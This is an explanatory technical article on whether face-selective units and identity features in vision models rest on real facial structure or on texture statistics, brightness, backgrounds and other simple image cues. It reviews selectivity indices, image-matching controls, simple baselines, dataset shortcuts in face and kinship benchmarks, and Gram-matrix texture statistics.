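# Do the face and identity features of vision models rest on texture and simple image statistics?

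## Face and identity features in vision models, and what might drive them

A vision model is a neural network that takes in an image and produces an output such as the name of an object, a description in words, or a list of numbers for telling one person's photographs from another's. Researchers who look inside such models often find parts that respond strongly to pictures of faces. In models built for face recognition, they also find patterns of response that follow individual people. Calling these "face detectors" and "identity features" may overstate what they do, because photographs of faces resemble one another in ways that have little to do with faces. Most show a smooth, skin-coloured oval near the middle of the frame, and a part of the network that responded only to such ovals would still respond to nearly every portrait. Researchers therefore need to test whether these features depend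 on the face and the person, or on texture, brightness and other simple properties of the picture. Many of the tests come from the study of human and monkey vision.

### Units, layers and embeddings

*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) describes a deep neural network as a very large collection of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, combines them, and passes the result through a nonlinear function to produce its response. The units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the pixels as input, and later layers take the output of earlier ones. Training adjusts the weights over many images until the output is mostly right. AlexNet, a 2012 network still used in much of the research on faces, was trained on 1.2 million photographs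 to sort images into 1,000 categories.

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image, and the responses of one filter form a map, or channel. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a convolutional network, has 256 channels of 13 by 13 positions. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, count every position in every channel as a separate unit, for a total of 43,264. Other researchers average over a channel and label the channel as a whole, so percentages of "face units" may not be comparable between papers.

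Vision transformers instead cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers, and update every list at each layer with information from the others. To summarize the whole image, they either carry an extra list through the layers or average the patch lists.

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers study directions instead. A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer, and its response is the weighted sum of their responses. One way to find directions is to use a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that reconstructs a layer's responses from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Here, a "feature" is any unit or direction whose response varies with some property of the image.

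### Training, and how face recognition works

What a network learns depends on the task it is trained on. Training on object categories rewards telling a dog from a chair. ImageNet, the usual image collection for this, has faces in many of its photographs but no category for them. Training on face identities rewards telling one person from another. Raman and Hosoya (2020), in *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties*, trained a network much like AlexNet to sort photographs by who was in them. Self-supervised networks learn without labels, by producing similar responses to altered versions of the same picture.

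A face recognition system has to deal with people who were not in its training images, so it cannot simply pick a name from a fixed list. It outputs an embedding, a list of numbers for each image. *FaceLiVT* (2025), a transformer model for mobile phones, takes in face images of 112 by 112 pixels, already aligned so that the features fall in about the same places, and puts out 512 numbers. To verify that two photographs show the same person, the system computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings *a* and *b*:

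cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Above a chosen threshold, the system declares a match. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, tested one version of ArcFace, a widely used face recognition model, on the photograph collection Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). They measured a mean distance of 0.290 between images of the same person and 0.996 between images of different people. With distance as one minus the cosine, the average similarities are about 0.71 and 0.004. A threshold of 0.4 would separate these averages, but individual pairs vary, and a lower threshold accepts more false matches as well as more true ones. For that reason, *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025)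 reports how many same-person pairs a model accepts at the threshold that lets through 1% of different-person pairs.

*Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) reports 98.7% to 98.8% accuracy on LFW for both convolutional and transformer models. It also reports 81.68% for an older set of ArcFace embeddings and 98.80% for a set regenerated with an aligned preprocessing pipeline, so image preparation greatly affects accuracy.

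A model's high score on face matching is little evidence of what in the photographs made two embeddings similar. Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020), in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, tested six commercial systems that beat typical human participants at matching faces. They also declared matches when one of the two images had been altered to change the person's apparent sex or race, which people would not do. The most accurate systems did so most often. Leroy and colleagues found that embeddings also vary with hair colour and image contrast, although the training labels identified only the person.

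### Finding a face-selective unit

The search for a face-selective unit, one that responds more to faces than to the other images in the test for whatever reason, follows a procedure from neuroscience. The experimenter shows the network a set of faces and a set of objects, records the unit's response to each image, and averages within each set. With *F* for the average response to faces and *O* for the average response to objects, the selectivity index is

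(*F* − *O*) / (*F* + *O*)

A unit whose average response is 8 to faces and 2 to objects scores (8 − 2) / (8 + 2) = 0.6. Equal responses give 0, and a unit that responds only to faces scores 1. Raman and Hosoya used 50 faces and 50 objects and set the threshold at 1/3, which corresponds to a response twice as strong to faces as to objects. They first subtracted the unit's response to a blank image, which can make an average negative. The score can then fall outside the range from −1 to 1 (8 and −2 would give 1.67), so such units need a separate rule.

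The index can mislead even when it is calculated correctly. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) used the same fraction for object classes, comparing the class with the strongest response to the average of the rest, and pointed out that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score. A unit with a low face index may therefore still carry information about faces. A high index can also mislead, because an average over many objects can hide one kind of object that activates the unit as strongly as faces do. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* addresses this by keeping a channel only if it responds most strongly to faces and clearly more strongly to them than to the second-highest category.

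The larger difficulty lies in the images. Suppose the unit with the score of 0.6 saw 50 portraits and 50 photographs of objects. The portraits contain faces and the others do not, but the two sets probably differ in at least five more ways:

- outline: an oval, against the varied outlines of chairs, bottles and cars
- centring: portraits put the face in the middle, often at a standard size
- contrast: dark eyes, brows and hair stand against lighter skin
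- colour: skin covers a narrow range of hues
- background: a plain wall or a blur, against a street or a kitchen

Any one of these could produce the 8 and the 2, and the index would be the same.

Baek and colleagues controlled for some simple image properties by using greyscale images and matching brightness, contrast, and the size and location of the object. They tested an untrained AlexNet with random weights and found that about 250 of the 43,264 units in its last convolutional layer were face-selective. These units responded more to intact faces than to faces with their parts scrambled, and they also responded to new sets of faces. The researchers concluded that random wiring can be enough to produce a primitive selectivity to faces.

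Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, got a different result. They picked candidate units with one set of images and checked them with two others, one in colour on a white background and one in black and white on scrambled backgrounds. In the final layer of trained networks, 3.6% of the units passed. Candidates from early layers and from an untrained network failed. The studies used different architectures, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Their checks also differed in a way that seems important. Baek and colleagues used new faces, while Janini and Cichy replaced the faces and everything the faces were compared with. A unit that responded weakly to some peculiarity of the original objects could therefore pass Baek and colleagues' check but fail Janini and Cichy's.

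### Four explanations of the same score

A score of 0.6 is compatible with at least four accounts of what the unit computes.

- A fixed pixel template. The unit in effect holds a picture of an average face at one place and size, and its response measures how well the image matches, pixel by pixel. Matching to templates is an old method in computer vision; *Individual differences in classification images of Mooney faces* describes the "eigenfaces" system, which recognised a new face by comparing it with stored patterns. Baek and colleagues found that the images that best drive their untrained units resemble an average face, which fits a template, although they also report that the units tolerate a fair range of shifts and changes of size.
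- Simple image statistics. The unit follows a quantity that one can compute from the pixels without recognising anything, such as mean brightness, contrast or the amount of fine detail. An image of something else with the same values would drive it equally well.
- Texture statistics. The unit follows averages of local filter responses over a region: so much smooth skin, so much hair. These averages stay much the same when someone cuts the face into tiles and shuffles them.
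- A real response to faces or persons. The unit follows the eyes, nose and mouth in their arrangement, wherever the face appears and however the light falls. For identity, it follows the person across different photographs and separates different people shown under the same conditions.

A unit may respond to a mix of these. The same possibilities apply to features that tell people apart. *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* trained a classifier on the responses of each layer and found that later layers separate people better, and that units selected for their response to identity account for nearly all of this ability. But two photographs of one person often share a hairstyle, a camera or a room, and a classifier can use any of these to tell people apart.

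### Comparing pairs of images

The selectivity index looks at one unit and two averages. To see how a whole layer sorts a set of images, researchers use a representational dissimilarity matrix, a table of how differently the layer responds to each pair. A common measure is one minus the correlation between the two sets of responses. Take three photographs: Anna from the front, Anna in profile, and Beth from the front. If the correlations are 0.8 for the two pictures of Anna, 0.3 for the two frontal pictures and 0.1 for the remaining pair, the matrix is:

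| | Anna, front | Anna, profile | Beth, front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, front | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Anna, profile | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Beth, front | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 |

The two pictures of Anna lie closest together, so this layer groups by person. If the 0.2 and the 0.7 changed places, it would group by view.

Raman and Hosoya computed the equivalent table of similarities for 25 people in 8 views. In the middle layers of their network, images of different people in the same view produced similar responses. In the top layer, images of the same person in different views produced similar responses, though the similarity was weaker between front and full-profile views, probably because the training set had few profiles. *A specialized face-processing network* (2015) condensed a table for 20 people in 37 views into one number, the average similarity between different views of the same person divided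 by the average similarity for the other pairs.

Because the table refers to images and not to units, it can also be used to compare a network with a brain. The top layer's table correlated at 0.53 with one from an anterior face area in macaque monkeys. However, the table does not show why two images are close together or far apart. Anna's two photographs may be close together because of her bone structure, or because her hair is red in both.

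### Two meanings of "texture"

Papers on faces use the word "texture" for both texture statistics, the local averages that survive shuffling, and surface reflectance, the colour and pattern of the skin, brows, lips and eyes, as opposed to the geometry of the face. Raman and Hosoya call something close to surface reflectance "appearance" and isolate it by warping every face to the same average layout, so that only the surface still varies. *Representations of facial features and surface quality in monkey area TE* varies the gloss of the skin, also a surface property. Shuffling a face destroys the pattern of its surface, since the brows no longer sit above the eyes, but leaves the texture statistics nearly intact. Texture statistics therefore bear on whether a feature needs the parts of a face in their places, while surface reflectance bears on whether it tells people apart by their colouring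 or by the shape of their heads. A model could depend heavily on colouring and still fail completely on shuffled faces, so answering one question does not settle the other.

### Why the label matters

In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) show how misleading a label can be. They gave vision models pictures of everyday objects in which people see a face, such as wood grain, and asked what kind of face it was, then removed the face. With the face present, two small open models that answer in words gave similar results. LLaVA-1.5 chose "Human" for 59% of the regions and Qwen2-VL for 51%.

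| Share of "Human" answers | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Face-like region | 59% | 51% |
| Same region, tiles shuffled | 25% | 59% |
| Background from the same photograph | 12% | 52% |
| Plain patch of the average colour | 0% | 100% |

LLaVA-1.5's answer depended at least partly on the face-like arrangement. Qwen2-VL's did not, and when the question listed only the names of the categories, its rate on plain patches dropped from 100% to zero. These results concern the models' answers, not their internal features, but a feature labelled "face" because it responds to faces could be misinterpreted in the same way. If the feature actually follows skin colour or a centred oval, it will miss a face at the edge of the frame or under green light and respond to things that are not faces. Any explanation of the model's behaviour that treats the feature as a face detector will be wrong in those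 cases.

For identity, *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) warns that image encoders can mix evidence about the person with background, clothing, hair and scene. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) varied how much background the LFW photographs showed and found that ArcFace and a similar model, AdaFace, were very accurate on tightly cropped faces. These two models evidently do not need the background, but they could still use skin, lighting and image quality, which remain in a tight crop.

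A wrong label also matters when people act on it. *SCOUT* (2026) finds named concepts in face recognition embeddings and uses them to edit the embeddings. If a direction named "older" mostly followed low contrast, an edit meant to change age would mostly change contrast. Researchers cannot rely on a standard score to catch this error. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared the usual measures of how interpretable the directions from sparse autoencoders are. They found that these measures do not correlate with one another or with a measure the authors had validated in a user study.

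## Simple image statistics and how well they do alone

Average brightness is the simplest image statistic that could make a unit appear face-selective. Suppose the portraits in a test average 140 on the usual greyscale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the photographs of objects average 70. A unit that only averaged the pixels would have a selectivity index of (140 − 70) / (140 + 70), or 1/3. It would therefore reach the threshold Raman and Hosoya set for face-selective units without any information about eyes, noses or mouths.

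Most test sets are probably less unbalanced than this, but subtler statistics can have the same effect. To account for a statistic, researchers can match the images on it beforehand, measure how well it does alone on the same test, or subtract its influence afterwards.

### From mean brightness to GIST

For an image of *N* pixels with brightness values *X*ᵢ, the mean luminance is

*m* = (1/*N*) Σ *X*ᵢ

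Contrast usually means the standard deviation of the same values, which is large when an image has both very dark and very light areas:

*s* = √[(1/*N*) Σ (*X*ᵢ − *m*)²]

Two images can match on both numbers and still have different luminance histograms, the counts of pixels at each level of brightness. For example, a dull grey face with a few bright highlights has a lopsided histogram. None of these quantities depends on where the pixels are, so shuffling every pixel of a portrait leaves them unchanged.

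The amplitude spectrum does depend on arrangement. Fourier analysis breaks an image of *n* by *n* pixels into a sum of gratings, which are patterns of smoothly alternating light and dark bars:

*X*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *A*(*u*, *v*) cos[2π(*ux* + *vy*)/*n* + φ(*u*, *v*)]

Here *u* and *v* are the numbers of light-dark cycles across the width and height of the image. The amplitude *A* is the strength of a grating, and the phase φ is the position of its bars. Gratings with few cycles (low spatial frequencies) carry blobs and blurred outlines, and gratings with many cycles carry fine detail. In photographs of natural scenes, amplitude is roughly proportional to 1/frequency, so a grating with 16 cycles has about half the amplitude of one with 8.

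Yoonessi and Kingdom (2008) point out that when you swap the amplitudes and phases of two images, the recognisable structure goes with the phases. A picture with the phases of a face and the amplitudes of a chair looks like a face. The amplitude spectrum is therefore a good candidate for a simple cue, while phase contains most of what people would call the picture's content.

Gabor energy is a local measure of the same kind. A Gabor filter is a small grating that fades out towards its edges, so it responds to bars of one width and orientation at one place. With two such filters a quarter of a cycle apart, and responses *g*₁ and *g*₂, the energy is

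*E* = *g*₁² + *g*₂²

The energy is high wherever such bars occur, whether the central one is light or dark. Many neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, behave roughly like this.

GIST averages Gabor energy within each cell of a coarse grid. A common setting uses 8 orientations, 4 scales and a 4 by 4 grid, which reduces an image to 8 × 4 × 16 = 512 numbers. Unlike Gram matrices and other texture statistics, GIST roughly records where the detail is. On an aligned portrait, one row of cells covers the eyes and another covers the mouth, so GIST includes some information about the layout of the face without detecting any facial features.

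Each of these quantities can vary with the face, with the person and with the occasion of the photograph:

| Statistic | What portraits tend to share | How people differ | How photo sessions differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean luminance | a well-lit face on a plain background | skin tone, hair colour | exposure, time of day |
| Contrast | dark eyes and brows on lighter skin | hair against skin, dark glasses frames | hard flash or soft light |
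| Amplitude spectrum | strong horizontal structure from brows, eyes and mouth | beards, wrinkles, fringes | focus, resolution, file compression |
| Phase | light and dark areas in the same places, after alignment | spacing and form of the features | angle of the head, cropping |
| Gabor energy, GIST | detail around the eyes, smooth cheeks | hairline, brows, outline | background pattern, direction of light |

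If all the photographs of Anna come from one afternoon, the exposure and the wall behind her identify her as reliably as her face does. Mean luminance depends on both her skin tone and the exposure, which isn't a trait of hers, so we can't separate the two from mean luminance alone.

### Making the images equal

The most direct control is to give every image the same value of the statistic and then measure the feature's response again. Willenbockel, Sadr and colleagues (2010), in *Controlling low-level image properties*, introduced a widely used toolbox for this, SHINE. To match mean luminance and contrast, SHINE expresses each pixel as a distance from its own image's mean, in standard deviations, and rescales it to a target mean *M* and a target contrast *S*:

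*Y* = *S* (*X* − *m*)/*s* + *M*

By default, the target mean and standard deviation are averages over the whole set. If the set is a portrait with a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 40, and a chair with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 60, the targets are 105 and 50. A pixel of 180 in the portrait and a pixel of 130 in the chair are each one standard deviation above their picture's mean, so both become 155. Both pictures now average 105, so the unit that only averages pixels would have an index of zero.

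Matching the histogram goes further, by giving every image the same set of pixel values in a different arrangement. The program sorts an image's pixels from darkest to lightest, then gives the darkest pixel the darkest value on a target list, the next pixel the next value, and so on. It breaks ties at random, which adds some noise.

To match amplitude spectra, the program applies a Fourier transform to each image and averages the amplitudes over the set. It then combines the average with each image's own phases, which keep the face recognisable, and transforms the result back into an image. Matching the spectrum alters the histogram and vice versa, so to match both, the researcher alternates between the two adjustments repeatedly.

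Selectivity that remains after this matching cannot be due to the matched statistic. A loss of selectivity is harder to interpret, because the unit may have been responding to the statistic, or the altered pictures may be too unusual for the network to process normally. Willenbockel and colleagues say that pictures with matched spectra typically look a bit cloudy, and that results are likely to be better for a set of faces than for a mixture of categories. A test of face selectivity needs a mixture of categories, so the method probably works least well for that purpose.

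Matching can also create a new cue. Willenbockel and colleagues give the example of a bright object and a dark object on the same mid-grey background. Giving both pictures the same average brightness makes the background behind the bright object darker than the one behind the dark object, so the objects can be told apart by their backgrounds alone. Researchers can avoid this by adjusting the foreground and the background separately.

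Matched images can still differ in anything the researcher did not match. For example, two images can have identical amplitude spectra but different GIST descriptors, because the spectrum measures the total amount of horizontal detail in the picture, while GIST also records roughly where it is. In studies of identity, matching brightness removes differences in lighting but also part of the difference in skin tone.

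Some researchers found that the brain first responds differently to faces and objects about 170 milliseconds after the picture appears, while others found differences at 50 to 80 milliseconds. Willenbockel and colleagues suggest that uneven control of image properties may explain part of the disagreement.

Equalising the test images does not undo what a network learned from unequal training images. *The SHINIER the Better* (Salvas-Hébert, Dupuis-Roy and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Python version of SHINE that also handles colour, shows this with two convolutional networks trained to sort cats from dogs. The researchers trained one network on pictures with a common luminance histogram. They trained the other on pictures in which all the cats had a histogram skewed one way and all the dogs had a histogram skewed the other way. At test, they mixed the two histograms so that they no longer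 predicted the animal. The network trained on matched images scored 77%, and the other scored 50%, which is chance. The experiment shows that a network can come to depend on a histogram, but not how often this happens, because natural photographs rarely contain a cue that predicts the category perfectly, as the planted one did.

### Running a simple model on the same test

A second control uses the same unaltered photographs, the same pairs or categories and the same kind of classifier, but replaces the network's responses with a simple image statistic. If this baseline scores about as well as the network, scoring well on the test does not require anything more sophisticated than the baseline.

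Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, used a model of V1 in this way. They called it a neuroscientist's "null" model because it should do poorly at recognising objects in the real world. But it outperformed the leading systems on the natural photographs that were popular as tests at the time. Pinto, DiCarlo and Cox (2009), in *How far can you get with a modern face recognition test set*, examined the same problem in face recognition, where the modern test set was LFW.

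Pinto, Barhomi and colleagues, in *Comparing State-of-the-Art Visual Features on Invariant Object Recognition Tasks*, describe the model as a set of Gabor filters over a range of orientations and spatial frequencies, with each response normalised against its neighbours and cut off at a threshold. It has no mechanism for handling changes of view, lighting or position. They report that it was still among the best single feature sets on LFW and several older face collections, and a key component of some of the best systems that combined many features.

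They compared this model, and an even simpler one that used the raw pixels of a 150 by 150 greyscale image, with five of the leading feature sets of the time. On Caltech-101, a standard collection of object photographs, all five beat the pixels and did about equally well. The researchers then rendered three-dimensional models at varying positions, sizes and angles, and placed them on random natural backgrounds that they never reused within a test. Most of the five did worse than the V1-like model at telling one rendered face from another. The ranking hardly changed with the choice of faces, the number of faces or the number of training images.

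Scores on ordinary photographs had therefore been a poor guide to which methods could cope with real variation. Deep networks have since replaced all five methods, which were designed by hand, but the weakness of the photographs as a test did not depend on the methods.

### Recognising people from a patch of wall

A baseline can also work on a part of the picture that should be useless for identifying the person. Shamir (2008), in *Evaluation of Face Datasets as Tools*, cut a small area without face or hair from every image in several face collections and tried to identify the person from that area alone. His program computed 2,633 numbers for each patch, including histograms, edge counts, Gabor responses and texture measures. It gave more weight to the numbers that best separated the people, then matched each test patch to the nearest training example. He trained on about 80% of each person's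 images, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

| Collection | People | Patch, in pixels | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale B | 10 | 100 × 300 | 10% | 99% |
| Essex | 100 | 42 × 100 | 1% | 97% |
| JAFFE | 10 | 25 × 200 | 10% | 94% |
| ORL | 40 | 20 × 20 | 2.5% | 78.8% |
| Indian Face Dataset, women | 22 | 42 × 80 | 4.5% | 73% |
| Indian Face Dataset, men | 39 | 42 × 80 | 2.6% | 58% |
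| Colour FERET | 994 | 100 × 100 | 0.1% | 13.5% |

Some of these results have an obvious cause. Each person in the Essex collection has a different background by design, and the ORL patches often include a bit of clothing. The JAFFE result is more surprising because the patches look blank. In Yale B, everyone sat in front of the same background, and the program still identified them almost perfectly. Shamir attributes such results to artefacts of how the images were acquired. Small shifts in lighting, focus or camera position between sitters would be enough to tell people apart.

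The low accuracy on FERET is also less reassuring than it looks, because it is still 135 times the chance rate. Among the first ten people in the collection, accuracy was about 61%, against 10% by chance. Much of the difference between FERET and the other collections may come from the number of people in each.

Shamir recommends taking each photograph of a person on a different day. *Multi-PIE* (2008) describes a collection that comes closer to this than its predecessor, PIE. The newer collection has 337 people, four recording sessions and a uniform background, while PIE had 68 people and one session. Having several sessions helps only if the researcher trains on some and tests on others, because a random split would put pictures from the same session in both the training and test sets.

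He also proposes a correction. With *C* for the accuracy on the faces, *B* for the accuracy on the background and *N* for the number of people, the corrected accuracy is

*P* = *C* − (*B* − 1/*N*)

On JAFFE, a method that recognised every face would get 1 − (0.94 − 0.10) = 0.16, which is far too low if it ignored the background. The subtraction would be right only if the method relied on the background whenever the background was informative, so *P* is better understood as a pessimistic lower bound than as the "actual" accuracy.

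### Kinship from a shared photograph

Kinship tests are the clearest example of a shortcut affecting a whole line of research. The task is to decide from two face images whether the people are close relatives. Researchers often collected related pairs by cutting parents and children out of the same family photograph. The two crops then share lighting, blur, tone, camera noise and sometimes a strip of background, while unrelated pairs come from different photographs. In *Comments on the “Kinship Face in the Wild” Data Sets*, Bordallo Lopez, Boutellaa and Hadid found that most of the related pairs in the two KinFaceW collections came from the same photograph, and recommended that researchers stop using the collections. *From Same Photo* (Dawson, Zisserman and Nellåker, 2018) reports that Bordallo Lopez and colleagues obtained competitive results just by comparing the average colours of the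 two images.

Dawson and colleagues built a stronger baseline. They searched the web for group pictures of people who were unlikely to be related, using terms such as "business meeting", and found 24,827 usable photographs with 145,618 faces. They then trained a network to decide whether two faces came from the same photograph. On new pairs, its equal error rate (the error rate when false alarms and misses are equally common) was about 7%. They applied the network to five kinship tests without training it on kinship, using part of each test only to choose the threshold.

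| Kinship test | Same-photograph detector | Median of published models | Best published model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KinFaceW-I | 76.8% | 78.8% | 96.9% | 71.0% |
| KinFaceW-II | 90.2% | 82.8% | 97.1% | 74.0% |
| Cornell KinFace | 76.7% | 79.0% | 94.4% | 67.2% |
| TSKinFace | 88.6% | 87.2% | 93.4% | 79.5% |
| Families in the Wild | 58.6% | 68.8% | 74.9% | – |

The detector beat people on every test that had a human score, and it beat the median kinship model on two of the five tests. Yosi Keller, who works on kinship recognition, later told Communications of the ACM that his group's algorithm had learned to spot crops from the same image, and that algorithms in other papers using the older collections had done the same. The magazine describes Families in the Wild as free of the problem. The problem is certainly much smaller in that dataset, but Dawson and colleagues still found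 a weak signal.

The detector's first stage was a network already trained to recognise faces. The researchers froze that network and trained only the layers above it, so its features still contained enough information to tell whether two strangers had stood in the same room. Some of this information may have been about the people, since a school photograph gathers children of the same age. But lighting and image tone probably contributed, and a direction in a layer of such a network could track them while appearing to track a person's identity.

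### Taking a statistic out of a dissimilarity matrix

The third control is arithmetic and suits cases where the researcher can neither alter nor replace the images. It uses three dissimilarity matrices for the same set of photographs. The model's matrix comes from a layer's responses. The identity matrix contains 0 for two pictures of the same person and 1 for pictures of different people. The pixel matrix contains, for each pair of pictures, one minus the correlation between their pixel values.

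Suppose that the model's matrix correlates at 0.50 with identity and at 0.40 with pixels, and that identity and pixels correlate with each other at 0.60, because photographs of one person tend to have similar lighting and backgrounds. Some of the 0.50 may then come from the pixels. The partial correlation between model (M) and identity (I), with pixels (P) held constant, is

*r*(MI·P) = (*r*MI − *r*MP × *r*IP) / √[(1 − *r*MP²)(1 − *r*IP²)]

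With the numbers filled in:

(0.50 − 0.40 × 0.60) / √[(1 − 0.16)(1 − 0.36)] = 0.26 / 0.733 ≈ 0.35

One can get the same result by using linear regression to predict both the model's matrix and the identity matrix from the pixel matrix, then correlating the residuals. Here the model's correlation with identity falls from 0.50 to 0.35, so pixel similarity, as measured, does not fully explain it.

A poor measure of pixel similarity makes the identity feature look better. If the pixel measure were noisier and both of its correlations were a fifth lower, at 0.32 and 0.48, the partial correlation would rise to 0.42. The method also removes only straight-line relations, and only for the statistics that someone thought to include. It can also understate the identity feature. If two pictures of Anna have similar pixels because of her colouring, holding pixels constant removes a real part of what distinguishes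 her. Because every picture contributes to many entries of the matrix, the entries are not independent and ordinary significance tests do not apply. The researcher should instead shuffle the picture labels many times to see what correlations arise by chance.

The example also shows why it can be impossible to tell which explanation is right. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variance that each matrix explains, which is 25% for identity alone and 16% for pixels alone. Together they explain about 27%. Only identity explains about 11 percentage points of this, only pixels explain about 2, and the remaining 14 could be due to either.

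Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2022), in *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance*, ran into this difficulty on a larger scale. They tested which of 16 models best predicts how different two faces look to people. The models included raw pixels, GIST, distances between facial landmarks, the settings of the Basel face model, and several deep networks. The Basel face model, which they also used to generate the faces, is a 3D morphable model (a statistical generator of faces with separate settings for shape and surface reflectance). On a large touchscreen, 26 participants arranged 232 pairs of faces by how different they looked, eight pairs at a time. The participants agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.80 between participants.

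A deep network trained on face identification predicted the judgments best, but GIST was in the leading group, along with several other networks and the Basel model. When 15 of the participants returned six months later to judge a new set of faces, the face network was no longer significantly better than GIST. Jozwik and colleagues call the amount GIST explained surprisingly large. Raw pixels did worse than the leading models.

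Several models, including the face network, explained a statistically significant but very small amount that the other 15 could not. The predictions of two models correlated at 0.81 on average, so other models also explained almost everything that any one model did. Pairs of faces chosen to make the models disagree would distinguish between them better.

The design also favoured GIST. Every face looked straight ahead under the same light, so the images differed only in the faces themselves, and any measure sensitive to small image differences would pick those up. The researchers say that their approach gave image-based measures their best chance, and they question whether GIST would do as well with natural changes of pose and lighting. The result shows that even a very close match between a network and human judgments of frontal faces need not mean that the network captures anything beyond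 Gabor energy. Given this design, it does not show that people judge faces by Gabor energy.

### What current benchmarks allow

*What is a Goldilocks Face Verification Test Set?* (2024) reports that recent systems exceed 99.80% accuracy on LFW, with only 12 pairs wrong. No simple statistic is known to come close to that, so the finding that V1-like features could compete on LFW is out of date. Papers still use the test set, including *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) and *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026).

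Newer test sets make some simple cues less useful. AgeDB-30 pairs photographs taken 30 years apart, so two pictures of one person cannot come from the same session and are unlikely to show the same hairstyle. CFP-FP and CPLFW emphasise differences in pose, which make any comparison of pixels less reliable, although a frontal and a profile picture could still come from the same event. Other sets pair people with their twins or with strangers who look like them, so similar colouring and hair are no longer enough to tell a match from a mismatch.

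Researchers usually split a test set into parts, or folds, and use some to set the threshold and the rest to measure accuracy. *What is a Goldilocks Face Verification Test Set?* also warns that the estimated accuracy is too high if the same person appears in both groups of folds. Its new test sets put each person in only one fold.

Specialised models such as ArcFace do not need the background, but general image encoders often receive the whole photograph. Hair is harder to exclude than background, since a tight crop removes long hair but may leave a fringe or the hairline. Hair is a legitimate clue to identity in daily life, and becomes a shortcut only when a test is meant to measure how well a model recognises the face itself. Shamir's method would help here, because it takes little effort to run a new benchmark on the hair alone or the background alone and report the score next to the main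 one.

### What follows from a strong baseline

A strong baseline shows that a test is weak, because a high score no longer distinguishes between good and bad reasons for the score, but it does not show that a network uses the same cue as the baseline. Dawson and colleagues come close to drawing that conclusion when they write that kinship networks are likely to be relying primarily on the same-photograph signal, which their table does not establish. The detector scored 90.2% on KinFaceW-II and the best kinship model scored 97.1%. That model could be one that detects shared photographs and does a little more, one that compares noses and chins, or any mixture of the two. Similarly, a friend of the ten people in JAFFE could name them all without looking at the corner of the picture.

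The suspicion was also plausible because a shared photograph is far easier to detect than kinship, networks tend to learn whatever reduces their errors soonest, and Keller's account of his own algorithm fits. But finding out what a given network does requires breaking the link between the cue and the answer, as Salvas-Hébert and colleagues did with their cats and dogs. For kinship, the test would use pairs of relatives from different photographs and pairs of strangers from the same photograph. A network that relies on the shared photograph would do worse than chance on these pairs.

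Defenders of the baseline argument can reasonably reply that they do not need to prove that the network uses the cue. Once a simple statistic accounts for the score, anyone who claims that the network has a high-level feature must produce evidence that the statistic cannot explain. This is the point of calling a V1-like model a null model. A researcher who reports that a layer "encodes identity" because it separates the people in Yale B has not yet shown why that description is better than "encodes the lighting in the top left corner".

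The reply seems right to me as a rule about claims, but it has limits. It leaves the high-level feature unproven without showing that the feature doesn't exist. The simple statistic also has to be available to the network. The wall behind the sitter, for example, can't be a rival explanation for a model that receives only a tight crop. Some baselines are also less simple than their name suggests. GIST records where the horizontal detail of the eyes and mouth lies, so a feature that GIST can explain may still depend on the arrangement of the face. Sceptics can always suggest one more statistic, so it is reasonable to expect them to name it and show that it works on the same images.

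## Texture as local image statistics

Texture statistics omit even the rough position information that GIST keeps. A unit that detects these statistics may respond strongly to every face in a test, and just as strongly to a jumble of skin, lashes and lips that does not form a face.

The vision scientist Bela Julesz proposed that texture perception depends on local correlations between visual features. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines a texture as an image region with the same statistics throughout. A picture packed with bottles is therefore a texture, even though a single bottle is an object.

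### The Gram matrix

*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* describes the modern form of Julesz's idea, which Gatys and colleagues introduced. A convolutional network trained on objects supplies the local measurements: *F*ᵢ(*p*) is the response of channel *i* of a layer at position *p*. The Gram matrix has one entry for every pair of channels:

*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₚ *F*ᵢ(*p*) *F*ⱼ(*p*)

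To compute an entry, one multiplies the two responses at each position and adds up the products. Suppose that one channel responds to dark horizontal bars and another to fine hair, and that each map has only four positions:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, original | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Hair, original | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bars, rearranged | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
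| Hair, rearranged | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

In the original, the entry for bars and hair is 2×1 + 0×4 + 1×0 + 3×2 = 8. After the rearrangement it is 3×2 + 1×0 + 0×4 + 2×1, which is the same sum in another order. The entry for bars with bars stays at 14, and the entry for hair with hair stays at 21. Rearranging only the hair map would change the entry for bars and hair to 2×2 + 0×0 + 1×4 + 3×1 = 11. The matrix therefore records that bars and hair tend to occur together, as they do in an eyebrow, but not where the eyebrow is.

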